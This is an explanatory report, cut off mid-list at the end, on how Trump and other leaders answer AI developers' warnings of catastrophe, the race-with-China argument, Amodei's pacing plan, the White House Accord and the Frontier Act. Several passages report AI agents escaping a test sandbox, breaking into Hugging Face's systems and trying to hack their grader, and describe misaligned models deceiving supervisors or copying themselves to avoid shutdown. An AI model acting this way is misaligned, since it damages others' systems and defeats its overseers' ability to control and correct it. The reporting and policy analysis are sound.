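# Why political leaders dismiss AI developers' warnings of catastrophe, and how the idea of a race with China affects their response

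## What have AI developers warned of, and what have they asked governments to do?

Since 2023 the heads and staff of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, have told governments that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some political leaders acted on the warnings. Others called them exaggerated or self-interested, or answered that losing to China was the greater danger, as President Donald Trump did in September 2026. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them.

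These warnings cover harms of very different sizes. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. *Existential risk* is its extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A cyberattack that shut down a continent's banks and hospitals would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it, so a leader can consistently prepare for such an attack and still doubt warnings of extinction.

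### How developers think harm could come about

One route to catastrophe is loss of control. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may end up pursuing aims that they never intended. Researchers call this misalignment. A misaligned model with enough skill at hacking or deception could get around its supervisors, who might then be unable to correct it or shut it down.

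Even without a misaligned model, a person with bad intentions could misuse AI to design a biological weapon, or to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview proves frontier models already threaten cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

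Both dangers grow if AI progress speeds up. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Developers fear that it could produce *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, before anyone knows how to supervise it. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "superintelligence" as its official name for AI in general, which makes some public statements hard to interpret. Many developers now favour *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Noahpinion, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, gives tighter security around biology laboratories and better alignment as examples of what the extra time could allow.

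*Race framing* is the habit of describing AI development as a contest that one nation will win. It works against pacing because it treats delay as loss. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the version common among American policymakers and think tanks, in which the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) wins because it will turn its head start into strategic advantage.

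### The warnings from 2023 to July 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. The statement contained no estimate of the risk and no request for any particular law. That helped people with quite different views to sign it, and it left governments to work out what treating the risk as a priority would involve.

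For the next two years Anthropic's own requests were modest. Amodei says this was because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. The company instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried most about biological weapons. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, he also described cyberattacks more effective than any before, swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets, and a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. Some critics call the laboratory evidence of misalignment artificial because researchers "entrap" a model in situations where bad behaviour is the logical choice. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood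 reproduces, Amodei replied that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards. That possibility is a reason to keep looking, but it does not establish how often such traps occur. Amodei also warned against "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of treating AI risk. In a review on his blog, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this caricatured people more worried than Amodei and ruled out most of the costly measures they propose.

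By June Amodei had moved from calling for disclosure to calling for mandatory testing. He proposed that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as its Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

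In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's first explanation, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models were working on a test of hacking skill, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

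About a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people eventually signed it, including Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

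The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow development later and took no position on slowing it now, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). CNN nevertheless reported the letter as a call to slow down, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies expect automated research soon, but weaker evidence that they want a slowdown.

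OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and Gold lists Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who backed him.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears of misalignment. NDTV reported that he warned AI could kill all humans, and that he left before his shares in the company became his to keep. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, took Coxon's interviews on Fox and CNN as a sign that the subject had moved from the internet to television.

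A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the slowdown that the July letter had only prepared for. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. In September readers had to take this largely on the companies' word. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, later provided some outside support after it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain was probably due to AI. A doubling is a large change, but it is still some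 way from the runaway process that the term "recursive self-improvement" suggests.

His other reason was the Hugging Face attack, which METR had investigated by then. Amodei described a swarm of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed members for the group and tried to hack the program that graded it. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is direct evidence of how the agents behaved, but Amodei extrapolated the future damage from the pace of progress, so a reader who expects slower progress has reason to discount his estimate.

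He also said that he saw little value in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive or act coherently. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

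The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer admits *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with employee-like access, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
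- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on democracies staying ahead of China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists what he asked for alongside the slowdown: no sales of advanced AI chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's). He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and his company, Anthropic, also holds that they must lead in developing and deploying AI. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a delay of a year or two could use up the whole lead unless *export controls* (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China) widened it or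 China slowed down as well.

His rivals' replies were friendly and short. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto records in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and Altman's promise covered only its first step.

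### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a federal law with five principles. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) both report the proposed duties and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

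| Principle | What the law would require | What happens already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess dangers when they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release | Anthropic has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, test the models | The major developers test before release, according to thezvi |
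| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors get employee-like access | Evaluators work inside Anthropic |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | The authorities can block training or deployment when capability passes a threshold and safeguards have not kept up | Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |

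Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It did so chiefly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators at the companies do not yet have the same full access as employees.

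Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. He also repeated his condition on China in more detail, saying the United States should stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and block people there from using data centres remotely, while seeking agreement with Beijing on safety.

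On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Amodei wants a statute and public authorities with the power to block a model, whereas OpenAI, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, relies on standards that the developers agree among themselves and does not specify who would verify them or what would follow a breach.

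### Executives, departing staff and outside scientists

None of these executives asks governments to stop AI development. Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely.

Others do ask for a pause or a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter in which Bengio, Musk and many AI researchers called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than the best model of the day. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus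 that developers can do it safely.

Other requests concern what outsiders can learn about AI companies. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked their employers to protect staff who speak publicly about risks, end agreements that forbid criticism, and provide an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. A government could require these measures without slowing any company down.

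A leader who refuses to halt American AI has therefore responded to Hinton and Bengio's request, but not yet to Amodei's, since Amodei also rejects a halt. It is harder to tell how far apart the two camps are. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, took part. If he would, he disagrees with the outside scientists mostly about what other countries could be persuaded to accept. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would not, in which case his position rests mainly on his confidence that developers can build the technology safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in the November essay.

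## How has the Trump administration answered?

Much of what President Trump said about AI in the autumn of 2026 follows from a policy his administration adopted in 2025, well before Coxon resigned or Amodei called for pacing. The administration's position is that the United States must lead the world in AI and that regulation is the main thing that could prevent it from doing so.

### The policy of 2025

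On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. (An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress.) Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever stood in the way of that aim, and write an action plan within 180 days. Trump did not mention the warnings of catastrophe in the order, and the only fault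 in AI systems that he raised was ideological bias.

Vice President JD Vance addressed safety at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Britain had hosted the first of these meetings in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* reports that Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. An Associated Press story in The Journal adds that he criticised the Biden administration for being far too averse to risk and said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that restrictions would unfairly favour the companies already leading the industry and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

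The action plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump says America's global competitors are racing to exploit AI and calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The first chapter, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with deregulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money. Later passages cover subjects such as open models, workers' skills and scientific research.

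The same chapter conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended that the government get better at testing models, and that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, run a programme to study how models reach their outputs and how people can control them. The reason it gave was that the armed forces cannot rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. So by the summer of 2025 the administration had accepted one of the developers' main premises, but it treated the problem as an obstacle to using AI and did not suggest that it might be a reason to build AI more slowly.

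The plan would still have left states free to pass "prudent laws", but by December Trump had become less tolerant of state regulation. In an order published that month (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

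The only law Trump named was a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophe. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that breach the constitutional right to free speech. Officials could try to use this instruction against the safety-disclosure laws that Anthropic supports in California, New York and Illinois. Trump wanted a single federal law to replace the state ones, but he listed subjects on which states could keep their own rules, such as child safety and data centres. Catastrophic risk is not on the list, although officials may add to it. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House's later national framework was still only a proposal in July 2026. The administration was therefore trying to remove state rules without having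 a federal law to replace them.

Trump had already been signing orders based on the race argument for more than a year and a half, so he did not invent it to fend off Amodei or Coxon.

### What Trump said in the autumn of 2026

Coxon's resignation post on 8 September drew more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly replied that he agreed and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Reporters began asking the president about it.

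Trump told one of them that week, "It's going to be fine," the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘It’s going to be fine’*. "We'll always have something to stop them," he said. "We'll have a little gear. Boom."

On 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned instead that "if we don't win AI" the country would be in a very bad position. He put the American lead over China at about a year, as Bloomberg reported in Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Amodei's estimate is similar, but he would use the lead to make time for safety work, whereas Trump thinks the country can't risk giving it up.

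Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. The next day, at the Irish Open golf tournament, Trump told reporters that "negative" forces were raising the subject and that "they're bringing up things that won't happen". The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) quotes these remarks but does not record him naming anyone. By 14 September he had gone further and denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI. According to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), he again said that the United States must keep its lead over China.

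In his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, Trump suggested "super intelligence" as a new name for AI because "artificial" can make the technology sound as if it isn't real, the Hungarian news site Infostart reports. A week later he made the name official in an order, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day he promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

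The renaming order binds only the federal government, whose agencies must use the new term in their correspondence, websites and reports as far as the law allows. Trump also tried to pressure others into using it. *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his post of 8 October declaring that the White House considers people who still use the old term "THE ENEMY". He did not say what would happen to them. On 28 November he complained about a Fox News presenter who had used the old term, and claimed that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new one mandatory. *Trump Renews War on 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), from the tabloid site RadarOnline, points out that the order gives the chairman no power to impose the term on news organisations.

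These posts attack a choice of words, so they should not count as attacks on the people who warn about catastrophe. The name change can still confuse the argument about risk. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a far more capable future AI, but the order applies the word to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including ordinary software that makes predictions and recommendations. When Hinton and Bengio ask for a ban on superintelligence, an official who follows the order could think they want to ban all AI.

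Trump's tone was more careful when he spoke to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and said "we have to be very careful" in managing them. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and would not allow it.

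Most outlets quote Trump as opposing "globalist regulation" of AI, but the version that White House pool reporters circulated has "robust regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) follows the pool version. The difference could matter because "globalist" refers only to international rules, while "robust" would also cover strict American laws. In both versions, however, Trump went on to reject "anything" that would control the technology, so his objection probably covers domestic law either way. Prokerala adds that the circulated excerpts identified no new order, bill or rule.

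Trump still accepted some international cooperation on AI. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He had also agreed with President Xi Jinping in September that their governments would talk about AI.

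### Five arguments

Trump and Vance have given five reasons for not doing what the developers ask. They often give these reasons together, but the reasons address different questions, and only some have changed.

| Argument | 2025 | September 2026 | APEC speech, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will not happen | The orders and the action plan do not claim this | "Things that won't happen" | There are "some bad elements" |
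| It can be stopped | The action plan funds research on control | "A little gear. Boom." | Careful management of the bad elements |
| The people warning have bad motives | Vance says that restrictions favour established companies | "Negative" forces and a "sick conspiracy" | No such charge in the reported passages |
| Losing to China is worse | "A race with adversaries for supremacy" | Failing to win would leave the country in "a very bad position" | The United States is "the world leader" |
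| The benefits are too great | Vance calls AI one of the most promising technologies in generations | AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution | "Almost completely good" |

**It will not happen.** Trump gave no reasons for this claim in any of the reported remarks, so it is hard to test. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is also a personal judgement, and a reader may reasonably doubt both. But Hubinger works on the problem, and he explained that he is worried because Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Trump's denial would be more convincing if he or his advisers had said where they think the researchers go wrong.

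**It can be stopped.** This claim is easier to check, because somebody would have to build the "little gear" that Trump described. Coxon, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, objects that an AI system is only code. It could copy itself to other machines, so switching off one computer might not stop it. Some members of Congress evidently think the government lacks a reliable switch, since a bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, would create a federal "kill switch" for AI agents. The White House had not formally commented on the bill when the newspaper reported on it in mid-September. In Trump's favour, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did little damage, and people have so far been able to bring every incident under control. But the disagreement is about more capable systems, and the July attack is weaker evidence about those.

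**The people warning have bad motives.** Even if this were true, the danger could still be real, because people with something to gain can be right. Trump also seems to have set the charge aside when it suited him. Two weeks after he denounced a conspiracy, he invited Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", to the White House to sign an agreement on AI safety.

**Losing to China is worse.** Trump and his officials have made this argument more consistently than any other. It appears in the action plan, the December order and his remarks of 10 and 14 September. People can accept it regardless of how dangerous they think AI is, since even someone who thought the risk of extinction was substantial could believe that a Chinese victory was both more likely and nearly as bad. More evidence of misbehaving models would therefore not be enough to answer it. The developers would also have to persuade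 the president that pacing can preserve the American lead, which is why Amodei ties his plan to export controls.

**The benefits are too great.** This argument, too, has hardly changed since Vance's speech in Paris. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States did not want to do anything that might destroy the technology's enormous potential, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. Amodei agrees about the potential, which is partly why he also opposes a halt. The argument works against stopping AI, but it is much weaker against a delay of a year or two, because most of the benefits would still be available afterward.

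*Dismissal*, in the strict sense, is a leader's public rejection of a warning as false, exaggerated or ill-motivated. Only two of the five arguments fit that definition: the claim that catastrophe will not happen and the charge of bad motives. A leader could fully accept the warnings and still make the other three. Trump used neither form of dismissal in the reported parts of the APEC speech.

The evidence that Trump changed his mind between Dallas and Shenzhen is fairly weak. He did not say what the "bad elements" were, and a person can worry about hacking or fraud without expecting extinction. The setting may also explain some of the difference. He was speaking in China, on a day when he was due to meet Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and talking about beating China would have been odd then. In early December, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, published by the Czech news site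 iDNES.cz, still described him as a president who does not share the fear that AI could escape human control.

### What the administration did

Three months before he told reporters that he had no concerns, Trump signed an order that gives the government an early look at the most capable models. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted the order. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government", which feared for its own computer systems.

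The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, gives the full text of the order. The process has three steps:

1. The National Security Agency and other bodies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
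3. The developer and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can repair their defences.

All of this is voluntary for the developer. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

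The order brought back a form of the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, and he signed it without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The site calls this a "full circle", but that overstates the reversal, because Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and the new review is voluntary. The White House did not present the order as a reversal. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order alongside the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies.

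Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). But it falls far short of the compulsory testing Amodei proposed that month. It covers only one of his four dangers, cyberattack, and does not let the government block anything. The details of the resulting framework are classified, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

The second measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is one page long. The companies promised four layers of control:

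- internal controls that monitor what their AI systems can do
- internal teams responsible for those controls
- independent auditors from outside the company
- an independent committee that oversees the internal teams.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the companies either run each layer of control themselves or hire others to do it. An auditor whom a company pays and can replace is in a weaker position than one who answers to the government. However, the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

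Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in early October. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group and that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts so that America continues to lead the world in the technology, iDNES.cz reports. That description did not mention safety, but the Force has since taken on follow-up work on the Accord.

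On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the companies that had signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that they agreed:

| Deadline | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls on critical matters, including alignment |
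| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

According to the Brazilian news site TNOnline's *EUA*, the controls will also cover cyber and biological security, and the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

According to the White House statement, the alignment controls are meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models accessed systems in this way in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. Trump had said in Ireland that the critics were describing things that would not happen, yet his own officials were asking companies to prevent a small version of one of them. The request shows that the officials regard misaligned behaviour as a present problem that somebody has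 to manage, though not that they expect a catastrophe.

The December dates at least let people check whether the companies keep their word, since by January anyone can ask each of the six firms who its auditor is. But the meeting took place three days after Amodei and Altman published their proposals for limits on AI development, and the reported commitments include no such limits. The companies did not promise to wait before using a new model to build the next one, and the government did not gain the power to make them wait.

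### Disagreements among officials

The president's words and his administration's acts may differ partly because his advisers disagree. In September a senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, were the most worried about an unchecked intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself and runs out of control. "Most of the administration is accelerationist," the source added, meaning that most officials want AI to develop faster. The source also said it was unclear whether Trump understood the technology.

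This account comes from one unnamed person in an industry with a stake in the outcome, and the remark about Trump's understanding is a guess. The claim about Bessent has some indirect support. The June order put his department in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws and made him one of three officials responsible for the framework on frontier models. But he may have received those jobs only because banks are obvious targets for hackers, so they do not prove that he fears anything worse.

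Bessent's concern about the risk does not mean he opposes the race. He sits on a Force that exists to keep America ahead, and he has not publicly signaled support for a slowdown. As far as one can tell, he agrees with Amodei that the danger is serious and that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they differ on whether the government should slow AI down in the meantime.

Reactions to the Accord also differed on whether the companies' promises are enough. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a critic of the companies' warnings, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu reads this as a claim that the work was done. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and the White House officials who were weighing binding rules may have agreed with him.

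Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, believes that many people in the federal government take the danger seriously but face great uncertainty and competing interests. Mehta sees the government's attitude changing but doubts that it is changing fast enough. By September, according to the same industry source, the companies were putting less effort into convincing the president than into working with members of Congress on possible legislation.

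## Which leaders and legislatures responded differently?

In 2023 the leaders of Britain, the United States and the European Union all publicly took the developers' warnings seriously, and each acted on them. Much of what they did has since lapsed or changed. But in 2026 members of both American parties, and officials in Europe and China, again responded differently from Trump.

### Three leaders in 2023

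Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. Their joint account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. The company heads had therefore raised the warning with Sunak privately six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction that they signed.

In a speech that October, Sunak repeated the statement. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued that a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, so instead of regulating he set up the AI Safety Institute, a state body whose researchers would test the most capable models. Until then, the companies had been almost the only ones checking their own products.

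Sunak also hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. This testing depended on the companies' goodwill, since the institute had no legal power to demand a model.

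President Biden imposed a duty. In July 2023 he had obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies, and on 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110, which used a Cold War law on defence production to make some of their disclosures compulsory. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that probably no existing model had reached. A company training such a model had to tell the government:

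- that it was training the model, or planned to
- how it protected the model's weights from theft
- how the model had performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could help make biological weapons or escape human control.

The order only required the companies to report, which is much less than Amodei asks for now. They did not need permission to train or release anything, and officials gained no new power to stop them if a test went badly.

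Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She called for a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about the climate. She also pointed to the EU's AI Act, but the warning can't have prompted that law, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, two years before the developers' statement. The warning may have had more influence on the duties that European legislators added after ChatGPT appeared, which require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

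### What was left by 2026

The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute continued to test frontier models, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so its work changed less than the new name suggests.

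The reporting requirement in Biden's order ended when Trump revoked the order, but the American counterpart of the British institute survived. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Both governments have removed the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they founded in 2023.

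The European commitments lasted best because they were in a statute. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. These rules were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and a change that became law in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is a concession to companies that complained about the burden, but it has little to do with catastrophe. Von der Leyen also got her panel of experts, or something close to it, when the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

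### The Frontier Act

The most developed American proposal on catastrophic risk is the Frontier Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft of a wider AI law on 4 June, then split it up because as many as eight committees would have had to consider the whole draft.

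The Frontier Act was introduced in the same week that OpenAI's escaped models made the news. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the incident as a reason for it. But the draft was seven weeks older than the bill, so the incident can only have added urgency to work that had already begun.

The bill uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, as Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

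- Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report safety incidents, and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the plan.
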